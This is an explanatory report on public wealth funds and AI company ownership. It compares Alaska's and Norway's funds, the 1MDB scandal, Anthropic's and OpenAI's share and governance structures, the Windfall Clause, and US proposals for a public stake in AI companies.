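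Inflation is a less visible threat. The principal keeps its purchasing power only if lawmakers move some of the fund's earnings into it each year. They didn't in 2025 or 2026, according to APFC's *Inside the Principal ERA What Changes Each Fiscal Year*. The missing transfer for 2026 was about $1.5 billion, or roughly $2,400 per dividend recipient. Skipping it didn't reduce that year's dividend, which probably helps explain why it caused much less public argument.

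By 2023, withdrawals from the fund had exceeded earnings in four of the previous five years, and outside observers thought the earnings reserve, the spendable part of the fund, could be empty within four years, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings*. Record realised income of $8.2 billion in the year to June 2026 has since refilled the reserve.

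The fund's trustees want to merge its two accounts and set a constitutional limit on yearly withdrawals. This would stop supporters of large dividends or higher public spending from draining the fund. But the legislature could still reduce the dividend to nothing unless the amendment also guaranteed residents a share of each withdrawal.

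## Norway's oil fund

Like Alaska, Norway saves its oil money, but its residents benefit through schools, hospitals and pensions instead of a yearly dividend. The fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.35 trillion, or $420,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million residents. Alaska's fund holds roughly a third as much per person.

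### From oil fields to the budget

The state takes most of the profit from Norwegian oil and gas before the fund invests anything. Oil companies pay 78% tax on their profits, which includes the 22% that other companies pay and a special petroleum tax. The state also has direct stakes in many fields, where it pays its share of the costs and receives the same share of the income. It owns 67% of Equinor, the largest producer.

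All the state's oil revenue belongs to the fund, which covers the part of the budget that other taxes don't. In practice, the state transfers only the difference. If it collects 650 billion kroner from oil and the rest of the budget is 550 billion short, 100 billion goes into the fund. If oil income then dropped to 400 billion and the shortfall stayed the same, the fund would pay out 150 billion.

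Since 1996 the state has put 5.6 trillion kroner more into the fund than it has taken out, according to *The investments* (2026) by Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the part of the central bank that runs the fund. Investment returns have added another 15.2 trillion, about two-thirds of the fund's value in June 2026.

Under a rule adopted in 2001, governments should, over time, spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, which they estimated at 4% a year until 2017 and 3% since. They can spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom. At the fund's latest value, 3% is about 660 billion kroner a year. The finance ministry says the fund's returns support roughly a quarter of the budget (plawiuk, 2025, *Norway Freezes $2.1 Trillion Oil Fund Ethics Rules to Protect Big Tech*). If the government paid the 660 billion directly to residents instead, each would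 get about $12,600 a year, twice what each Alaskan would get if Alaska paid out its fund's whole yearly draw.

The rule is a political agreement, and parliament could spend more than it allows with an ordinary budget vote. The rule has looked cautious so far, because the fund has earned 4.51% a year after inflation and costs since 1998, and 6.24% over the past ten years.

The fund can't invest in Norway. Spending so much oil money at home would push up prices and the krone, which would hurt other exporters, and politicians would be tempted to use the fund to rescue local companies. The ban also spares Norway most of the conflict of interest a government faces when it regulates companies it partly owns. A separate state fund does invest at home. European Pensions' *Government Pension Fund Norway returns 7.4% in H1* (2026) reports that it returned 7.4%, or 31.4 billion kroner, in the first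 half of the year, which implies that it is about 2% of the oil fund's size.

### AI holdings and results in 2026

On average, the fund owns 1.5% of every listed company in the world. The Straits Times' *Norway’s wealth fund holds US$1.2 billion stake in SpaceX* (2026) gives the fund's stakes in several large technology companies at the end of June. The gains in the last column are from NBIM's *First half 2026* (2026) and are converted at 9.5 kroner to the dollar.

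| Company | Share owned | Value | Gain in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.28% | $62 billion | $5 billion |
| Apple | 1.24% | $52 billion | Under $5 billion, or a loss |
| Alphabet | 1.17% | $50 billion | $6 billion |
| Microsoft | 1.27% | $35 billion | Under $5 billion, or a loss |
| TSMC | 1.7% | $34 billion | $13 billion |

These five holdings made up about a tenth of the fund. Its two biggest gains came from Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which together earned it 265 billion kroner in six months, or about $5,000 for every resident of Norway. Nine of the ten companies that earned the fund the most make chips or chipmaking equipment, and the tenth is Alphabet. The ten companies together earned it 857 billion kroner, equal to almost half its total return.

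| Quarter of 2026 | Return | Gain or loss in billion kroner |
|---|---|---|
| First | −1.9% | −636 |
| Second | 11.5% | 2,389 |
| Third | −0.5% | −278 |

Large American technology companies caused most of the first-quarter loss, The Next Web reported in April. Bonds caused the third-quarter loss, falling 3.5% while shares gained 0.5% (The Jakarta Post, *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter*, 2026). The fund was still up about 9% over the first nine months of the year.

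NBIM estimates in a stress test that a correction in AI shares would cost the fund more than a third of its value, or nearly 8 trillion kroner. That is more than all the oil money the state has put in, net of withdrawals. The amount the government could spend each year under the 3% guideline would drop from about 680 billion kroner to around 440 billion, though governments could phase in the cuts.

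NBIM's deputy chief executive, Trond Grande, said in October that it had for some time held less than the market's share of some big technology companies, according to 中财网's *全球最大主权财富基金三季度亏损近300亿美元，继续对大型科技股保持谨慎* (2026). But he also said that the fund has little room to depart from its benchmark index, so it can't avoid most of the losses if those shares fall.

### Who decides what

NBIM's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026) describes the fund as the property of the Norwegian people, whom the government and parliament represent. Authority passes down a chain:

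- Parliament passes the law that governs the fund and votes on how much of its money the budget can use.
- The finance ministry writes the investment rules. It chooses the benchmark index and limits how far the portfolio can depart from it.
- The executive board of Norges Bank, the central bank, is responsible for carrying out the rules.
- NBIM buys and sells the investments and votes the shares.

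Ministers therefore decide how much risk the fund takes but don't pick companies. NBIM mostly buys some of everything in the index, which keeps its costs at about 0.04% of the fund's value a year. The fund's returns have beaten the index by an average of 0.24 percentage points a year since 1998.

The rules generally limit the fund to 10% of the votes in any company, so it can't take one over. Sweden's five wage-earner funds could together have held 40%, which is one reason business owners found them more threatening.

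### Ethical exclusions

Since 2004 the fund has also had ethical rules for excluding companies, such as those that make certain weapons or contribute to serious human rights abuses. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which ones to exclude, and in recent years Norges Bank made the final decision.

Norway suspended this system in November 2025 after a fierce public debate about the fund's investments linked to Israel. The pensions magazine IPE reported that this was partly because the old rules might have forced the fund to sell some of its largest technology holdings. Parliament asked for a review on 4 November, and the government appointed a committee three days later, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025). Under the interim rules, the Council on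 Ethics passes information to Norges Bank but no longer recommends exclusions.

NBIM made no new exclusions in the first half of 2026. It can still sell shares if it thinks a company's conduct makes it a bad investment, and did so 58 times in 2025, according to OneStop ESG.

The committee reported in October 2026. It wants Norges Bank to try to influence a company before excluding it, and to decide for itself how to respond, without a recommendation from the Council, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (NHH, 2026). It would also let the fund buy shares in some nuclear weapons producers based in allied countries. Critics immediately attacked that proposal, according to *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026). *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) adds that the committee would allow economic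 considerations to override ethical ones. The government plans to have a new framework in place from 2027.

The suspension makes it seem less likely that a public fund would discipline AI companies. Excluding a small weapons company barely affects the fund. Its holdings in Microsoft and Alphabet alone were worth $85 billion in June, and selling them would have left its portfolio very different from its benchmark. A public fund's threat to sell its shares in a few companies becomes less believable as it depends more on them.

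### What a 1.5% owner can do

The fund voted on 75,757 resolutions at 6,899 shareholders' meetings in the first half of 2026, and its staff held 2,058 meetings with companies. These figures show how active the fund is, but not how much it influences companies. A shareholder with 1 or 2% of the votes can change the result only when a vote is close, although the fund publishes its votes five days before each meeting and other investors may follow its lead.

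Tesla shows the limits of the fund's influence as a shareholder. In November 2025 the fund, which owned a little over 1% of the company, voted against a pay plan that could give Elon Musk shares worth up to $1 trillion. The plan passed with more than 75% of the votes.

Some AI companies also have share structures that give outside shareholders almost no influence. Musk has more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and Alphabet's two founders hold about half of the votes there. NBIM has published a position paper on companies with several classes of shares, and it now warns that shareholders' rights are weakening around the world. So far it has kept buying such companies' shares, as an index investor largely has to.

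The fund also supports employee ownership. *Why Employee Share Ownership Matters for Long-Term Value Creation* (Tangen, Smith Ihenacho and Nanda, 2026) sets out NBIM's official view that share plans work best when companies offer them to the whole workforce on top of normal wages. The paper mentions the risk that AI will concentrate value among a small group, and acknowledges that employees could lose their jobs and savings at the same time. IPE reports that NBIM plans to make employee ownership part of what it expects of companies.

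Since 2013 the fund has voted for 98% of the share plans that managers proposed, according to Tangen and colleagues. But those managers already wanted a plan. Nothing in the fund's statement shows that it has persuaded a reluctant company to adopt one, which would be more impressive. Its position is still slightly relevant to the SK Hynix dispute, where some shareholders are fighting the bonuses in court, because it shows that a very large investor can regard employee ownership as good for its own returns.

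### Buying shares and being given them

Norway has made a lot of money from AI without having a large AI industry. Its success is a weak reason for other governments to start buying technology shares, because a share's price already includes the profits investors expect.

If investors expect an AI company to pay out $10 billion a year indefinitely and want a return of 8%, they will value it at $125 billion. A public fund that buys 1% pays $1.25 billion and receives $100 million a year, the same 8% it could have expected from any other share with similar risks. The company may be putting millions of people out of work, but if investors had expected that when the fund bought its shares, the price already included the resulting profits.

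The table shows what happens if investors then learn that the profits will be higher or lower than they thought.

| Yearly profit | Value of a 1% stake | Gain if the fund bought it | Gain if the fund received it free |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $0.63 billion | −$0.63 billion | $0.63 billion |
| $10 billion | $1.25 billion | 0 | $1.25 billion |
| $20 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |

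A fund that buys its stake earns an extra return only if AI beats expectations. AI did so recently, which is why the Norwegian fund's technology shares returned 25% in the first half of 2026, but nobody can count on it happening again. If a fund receives its stake free, it is $1.25 billion better off whether or not AI beats expectations, and the company's existing shareholders are worse off by the same amount.

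Buying shares could still be worthwhile as insurance. If AI profits turn out far higher than expected, more workers may well lose their jobs, and the fund would have more money when people needed it. The ordinary return on shares is also useful to a country that can afford to save and wait. But to buy them, most governments would have to raise taxes, cut spending or borrow.

Norway's oil fund stores and invests money that the state raises by taxing oil companies and keeping stakes in the fields. Those taxes and stakes transfer wealth from private owners to the public, so they are more important to copy than the fund itself. The closest equivalent for AI would be a tax on AI profits or a stock levy, with a fund to hold the proceeds.

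Oil is also easier to tax than AI. An oil company can't move a Norwegian field abroad, whereas an AI company has some choice about where it builds data centres and reports its profits. Norway's 78% rate is less harsh than it looks, because the state shares the costs. If the whole tax worked as the special part roughly has since 2022, and a field cost 100 to develop and brought in 150, the state would cover 78 of the cost and take 117 of the income, making 39. The company would put in 22 and get back 33, a 50% return, which is the same rate of return it would earn with no tax.

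Few governments would want to do that for AI. On the same terms, the US government would have had to cover about $330 billion of the roughly $420 billion that large technology companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. It would lose most of that money if the investments failed.

The fund also can't invest in most private AI laboratories. It may hold shares in an unlisted company only if the company's board has said it intends to list, and in 2024 the finance ministry turned down NBIM's request to invest in private companies more generally. The fund has small indirect interests in some laboratories through Microsoft and Alphabet, but a laboratory's early investors can make most of their gains before the fund is allowed to invest.

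SpaceX went public in June 2026, and at the end of that month the fund's 0.05% stake was worth $1.22 billion, which implies a value of about $2.4 trillion for the whole company. Investors had begun to question its valuation of 77 times expected revenue. Earlier shareholders had already received the gains from years of growth, and a fund that bought at that price could do well only if SpaceX grew even faster than optimistic investors expected.

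Not every country could save on Norway's scale. The United States would have to own about nine-tenths of the world's listed shares to hold as many per person as Norway does.

### 1MDB

State funds can go badly wrong, as one did in Malaysia. The government set up 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB) in 2009 to attract investment and develop the economy. US prosecutors say that officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from it over the next six years. Some of the money went on a superyacht, paintings and the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*.

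1MDB had no oil surplus to invest and relied on debt. In its first big deal, it put $1 billion into a joint venture with a little-known oil company, and $700 million of that went to a company controlled by Jho Low, a financier with no official position at the fund. In 2012 and 2013, Goldman Sachs helped it borrow another $6.5 billion, and much of that money also disappeared.

The prime minister, Najib Razak, was also finance minister and chaired the fund's board of advisers. The fund's articles required his approval for major decisions. About $681 million ended up in his personal bank account. During the investigation, he replaced the attorney general. Voters removed him in 2018, and he has been in prison since 2022. In December 2025 a court sentenced him to another 15 years. Malaysian taxpayers had to repay much of the debt.

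Norway's rules would have blocked most of this. A minister can't tell NBIM to invest in a friend's project, and the fund invests only abroad, almost entirely in assets with a public market price. It also publishes a full list of its holdings, so a missing $700 million would be hard to hide. But formal rules were not enough in Malaysia, where 1MDB had a board and two of the world's largest accounting firms signed its accounts. Norway's safeguards work partly because its courts, press and central bank are independent enough to enforce them.

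A fund that received shares directly from private AI companies would lack one of these protections. Unlisted shares have no market price, so officials would have to negotiate the value of each stake and the terms on which the public held it, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether the deal was honest.

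## Who owns OpenAI and Anthropic

Norway's oil fund could not invest in most private AI laboratories while their value was rising fastest. The companies and people who could invest made very large gains. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, belongs to investors, its staff and a charitable foundation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, listed its shares first, on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. OpenAI has also been preparing to list, but it currently publishes much less about its finances than Anthropic does.

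### Anthropic's shareholders

Seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in January 2021. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that each owned about 240 million shares by September 2026. Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), which made each founder's holding worth about $20 billion.

| Holder | Shares | Value at $83 | Votes |
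|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.94 billion | $161 billion | None |
| Google | 1.77 billion | $147 billion | None |
| The seven founders | 1.69 billion | $140 billion | A majority of most votes, through one special share |
| Buyers in the IPO | 0.98 billion | $81 billion | One per share, within a limit |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | $70 billion | None |

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic's issued shares, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They paid about $51 billion for holdings now worth $308 billion. Amazon also has notes it could exchange for more shares, which would raise its stake from 14.6% to 23.6%. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares at the IPO price.

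The share counts allow a rough guess at what employees own. Amazon's percentage implies about 13.3 billion issued shares, while a valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion, presumably because the higher figure includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Amazon's notes and the Public Benefit Fund could explain half of the gap. The other half would be worth around $200 billion, and employees' options and share grants probably make up much of it. Employees also own some of the shares already issued.

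Amazon and Google also make money from Anthropic by renting it computing power and by keeping a fee when customers buy Claude through their cloud services. Cloud marketplaces, including Microsoft's, brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A citizen who owned Anthropic shares would get no part of those rents and fees.

### Capital per employee

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Over nine months it lost $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, as Lévesque (2026) notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*.

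Anthropic also reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of the year, but this was mostly an accounting effect. Investors held Anthropic notes that they could exchange for shares. As the shares rose in value, so did the notes, and the company had to record the increase as a loss even though it paid out no cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the same period.

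Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing. That includes at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. The table shows these sums per employee for two assumed workforce sizes.

| | Total | Per employee, with 5,000 staff | Per employee, with 10,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the IPO price | $1.5 trillion | $300 million | $150 million |
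| Computing commitments | $895 billion | $179 million | $90 million |
| Yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate | $68 billion | $13.6 million | $6.8 million |

Even with 10,000 staff, the company's commitments per employee are about 30 times rural electric cooperatives' assets per employee. This exaggerates the difference, because the commitments are future bills spread over many years, while the cooperatives already own their assets. But no reasonable correction would make the sum small enough for workers to cover from their savings. An ESOP for 10,000 employees would need about 2,000 years to buy the company at the legal cap on contributions.

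According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the IPO and still held $131 billion of it. The IPO and the private sale brought in about $105 billion more before fees. This cash would cover about a quarter of the company's computing commitments, so customers or new investors will have to supply the rest. The Public Benefit Fund's stake was 5% of the company in June, counting all promised shares, and dilution has already reduced it to about 4.7% after the November sales.

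### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each.
- Class N shares, which Amazon and Google hold, have the same claim on profits but no votes, except where the law requires them.
- The founders' company holds the only Class F share. It has 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no claim on profits.
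- A trust holds the only Class T share, which elects a majority of the board and has no claim on profits.
- Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters and no claim on profits.

Public shareholders can therefore never outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. Issuing new shares can't dilute the founders' share either. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), if most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. It lapses once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

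Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The founders' share determines who fills the other three seats. The trustees, who include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, own no Anthropic shares. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic designed the trust to keep the company committed to safety while investors earned a profit.

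It is hard to judge how independent the trust will be in a dispute. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026). Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. On that reading, employees' votes would matter more than their limited scope suggests. The trust exists to protect Anthropic's mission, and its power over the board gives the public no claim on the company's profits.

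### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a business that could take investors' money but limited what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Any returns above the limits would go to the nonprofit.

In October 2025 OpenAI removed its cap on investors' returns and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic has the same legal form. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts Microsoft's stake at 27%, which leaves 47% for employees and other investors.

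To compare the two arrangements, suppose that the caps had allowed all investors together to receive $200 billion.

| Total the company pays out over its life | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0 | $26 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.8 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

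The stake is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well, but the cap is far better if AI makes OpenAI enormously profitable. The nonprofit also has a warrant that entitles it to extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would make up some but not all of the difference.

But the cap would have become less valuable as OpenAI raised more money. If new investors had put in $100 billion with a cap of ten times their investment, they could have taken another $1 trillion before the nonprofit received anything. Investors also disliked the arrangement, which was too complex for ordinary capital markets according to Market Memo, a business newsletter. Lévesque argues that leading AI companies all end up choosing money over their mission when the two conflict. The end of the cap fits her argument well, although the foundation kept a large stake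 and its legal control.

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had put $64.6 billion into OpenAI by November 2026 and owned about 13% of it, according to 新浪网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). It invested $30 billion of that in 2026. The figures for the foundation and Microsoft date from the restructuring, and share sales since then have probably diluted both stakes.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares at the end of 2025. If the shares were 26% of the company, OpenAI was worth about $540 billion, or $108 million for each of an assumed 5,000 employees. Lévesque cites figures showing that OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its computing commitments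 at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $280 million per employee on the same assumption.

### Who controls OpenAI

Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business. A safety committee within the foundation can also stop the release of a model. These powers give the foundation more formal authority than Anthropic's trust has.

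Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, however, so they are largely supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks it would be hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the problem. Zico Kolter, who heads the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the business's board but cannot vote.

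The events of November 2023 show more about who controls OpenAI than its governing documents do. The nonprofit's board had full legal authority and used it to fire Altman. Staff revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. OpenAI's employees had no vote, but they could threaten to leave together, much as South Korea's chip workers could threaten to strike.

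### Who has received money so far

Employees have been able to sell some of their shares. Current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion worth in October 2025, according to press reports. At Anthropic, existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of stock in the IPO, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The shares could fall below their IPO price before then.

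Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Together they would keep about 2% of the company and all the votes attached to their special share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which a donor can't take money back. Those shares were worth about $380 million, or 2% of his holding, and he still votes them.

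Employees may also donate large amounts. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, cited by Pollard, estimates that the leading American AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year to what donors intend to give. That is about $110 per American. However, the donors will decide who gets the money, and much of it may go to people in poorer countries or to animal welfare.

The OpenAI Foundation has given away very little compared with its wealth. In 2025 it made grants of about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or $1 for every $4,000 of assets. It then approved another $1 billion in the eight months to December 2026 and paid out several hundred million, according to 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). If the foundation paid out 5% of its assets a year, as Alaska's fund does, it would give more than $8 billion annually, though a new foundation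 can't responsibly spend billions at once, and shares in a private company are hard to sell.

Some of the gains reach ordinary people through public pension funds. Anthropic named the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan among the investors in its September 2025 funding round, alongside state funds from Singapore and Qatar. That round valued the company at $183 billion, so the teachers' stake is probably now worth several times what the plan paid. Most pension funds could not buy shares until Anthropic listed, and the share price already reflects very high expectations.

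### Which promises are enforceable

Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund in October 2026. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an initial 5% of the company's shares, with another 2% "at the board's discretion" for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The money could go to charities or directly to "specific populations", such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. If the fund gave away 5% of its $70 billion each year, it could pay $10 to every American or $35,000 to each of 100,000 displaced workers.

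But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so until it gives something away, its shares in effect still belong to Anthropic's shareholders. Anthropic chose a company over a charity to allow different kinds of giving. A company can pay individuals more easily, but outsiders don't get the legal protection that charitable assets have. *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that neither company had decided who would choose the beneficiaries or how much it would disclose.

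| Promise | Who could enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's use of its assets for charity | State attorneys general | The foundation decides what to fund and how fast |
| Foundation's power over OpenAI's board | The foundation and California's attorney general | Directors may not use it |
| Trust's election of Anthropic's board majority | The trust, under the company's charter | Founders and employees may be able to overrule it |
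| Both companies' duty to weigh the public benefit | Shareholders above a minimum size | The public can't sue |
| Anthropic's 5% fund | No outside beneficiary | Anthropic owns the fund |
| Founders' 80% pledge | Probably nobody, until they sign binding gifts | Founders choose the timing and the recipients |

Delaware law lets shareholders sue over the public benefit duty only if they hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company. American courts are also reluctant to enforce a promise to make a gift unless someone has relied on it or given something in return. The founders may well keep their word, but a displaced worker couldn't base a legal claim on it. The same is true of Elon Musk's promise to give every American child one SpaceX share in 2027, which The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports.

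### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, working with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a binding version of such promises in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI company would sign a contract to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large. Signing would cost little, since most companies would never owe anything, and a company would find it easier to commit before it knew it would make such profits.

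The payment rises with the company's profit as a share of world output. In one illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing on profit up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profit between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profit above 10%. The schedule uses a world output of $120 trillion a year.

| Yearly profit | Payment | Payment as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0 | 0% |
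| $300 billion | $1.8 billion | 0.6% |
| $2 trillion | $171 billion | 8.5% |
| $15 trillion | $3.7 trillion | 24% |

SK Hynix would already pass the first threshold with its forecast operating profit of about $180 billion for 2026, but would owe only $600 million. A company earning $2 trillion, far more than any company ever has, would owe about $21 for each person in the world.

Profit is a weak trigger for a clause that requires an AI company to share its gains. Anthropic reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion and made its founders about $140 billion while reporting an operating loss for the year so far. A company can keep its profit low for decades by spending on computing, or move profit to a subsidiary that never signed the clause. Shares given at the start avoid this problem because their value can rise even if the company reports no profit.

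Enforcement gets harder as the sums grow. Somebody needs the legal right to sue, and a contract with an independent charity could provide it. Shareholders might challenge the payments, although O'Keefe and colleagues thought American law would probably allow them, since courts give directors a lot of freedom over corporate giving. A company that earned several per cent of world output could also have enough political influence to get the contract changed, or enough money to fight it for years. A company that signed alone might find it harder to raise capital than its rivals.

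No leading AI company appears to have adopted the clause. OpenAI's profit cap, which came a year earlier, was similar and would have taken much more, but it lasted only six years. Anthropic's fund copies the idea of a rising share but ties that share to the company's value, which avoids the problem with profits. A tenfold rise in value would trigger five steps and bring the fund's total to 15% of the company if each 50% step is measured from the previous one, or 18 steps and 41% if each is measured from the original baseline. In either case, the board could decide to add nothing.

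## American proposals for a public stake in AI companies

Anthropic set up its Public Benefit Fund voluntarily, but Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to require AI companies to give half their shares to a public wealth fund. OpenAI and President Trump's Treasury and Commerce secretaries, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, have suggested other ways to give the public a stake. Congress has passed none of these plans.

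| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's proposal | Bessent's idea | Lutnick's idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of each company | 50% | Reportedly 5% | Not settled | Not settled |
| Compulsory | Yes | No | Not settled | Not settled |
| Who would hold the shares | A federal fund | A public wealth fund | Children, in their own accounts | A sovereign wealth fund |
| Latest known status | In committee | Under discussion in July 2026 | Under discussion in June 2026 | Under discussion in June 2026 |

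### What the Sanders bill would take

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time stock levy on companies that earn more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robots.

The bill's "50% tax" on shares requires the fund to hold half of all shares after the levy. A company with 100 shares would therefore have to issue 100 new ones to the fund, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains. Issuing only 50 would give the fund 50 out of 150 shares, or a third of the company. The existing shareholders would keep their 100 shares, but their stake would fall from the whole company to half.

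Whenever the company issued more shares, including shares for employees, it would have to issue the same number to the fund. This would protect the fund's stake from dilution, which has already reduced the stake of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund.

The fund would receive half of every class of share. At Anthropic, that seems to mean duplicating the founders' special share and the share that elects most of the board. The bill doesn't explain how two holders would divide powers designed for a single holder.

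Companies would also have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses, though large companies often need a year or more to split off a single division. An AI company could not own, be owned by, or share directors with a company in another kind of business. Read literally, this would force Amazon and Google to give up stakes in Anthropic that were worth $308 billion at the IPO price.

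The levy would not cover companies that use AI without selling it. If an insurer replaces half its staff with OpenAI's software, the public would own half of OpenAI but would get none of the insurer's savings. If strong competition leads AI suppliers to cut their prices, most of the gains from automation could go to customers like the insurer.

The bill has one sponsor, and the Senate Finance Committee had taken no action on it by August, according to BillTrack50. Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, although Sanders could reintroduce it.

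### Where $1,000 a person would come from

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million residents. If the fund held only a one-third stake in the companies, it would be worth $4.7 trillion and could pay each resident about $690 a year.

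But the bill doesn't guarantee anyone a payment. Congress would have to approve the money each year and could spend it on health care, education or housing instead. Alaska's dividend shrank under a similar arrangement.

The fund would also need cash, but most of its wealth would be in shares of companies that pay small dividends or none. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor that he doesn't expect normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time".

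For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because the other shareholders would get the same amount per share. That is more than the nearly $600 billion that forecasters expect companies to invest in AI in the United States in 2026. Anthropic's part of the $700 billion, at 5% of its IPO valuation, would be $75 billion a year, which is more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. If the companies paid dividends of 0.5% of their value, the fund would receive $35 billion, or about $100 per resident.

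The fund might sell shares to make up the difference. The bill bars any payout that would require a sale, though it seems to let the fund's managers choose to sell. But selling 5% of the holdings each year would reduce the public's stake from 50% to about 30% after ten years. In the first year, the fund would have to sell $350 billion of shares, more than three times what Anthropic raised in its IPO.

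The government could also borrow the money and count on the shares to rise by more than the interest. If they fell, taxpayers would still owe the debt.

### Who would bear the losses

Sanders's office claims that if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". This is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares and so couldn't lose money it had put in.

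A fund that owns half of a company bears half of its losses. If AI companies lost half their value, the fund would fall from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion and the payout from about $1,030 to $515 per person. People who had come to rely on the payout would have less income, and any health or housing programme that the fund paid for would have less money. Many people might also lose their jobs in the same crash.

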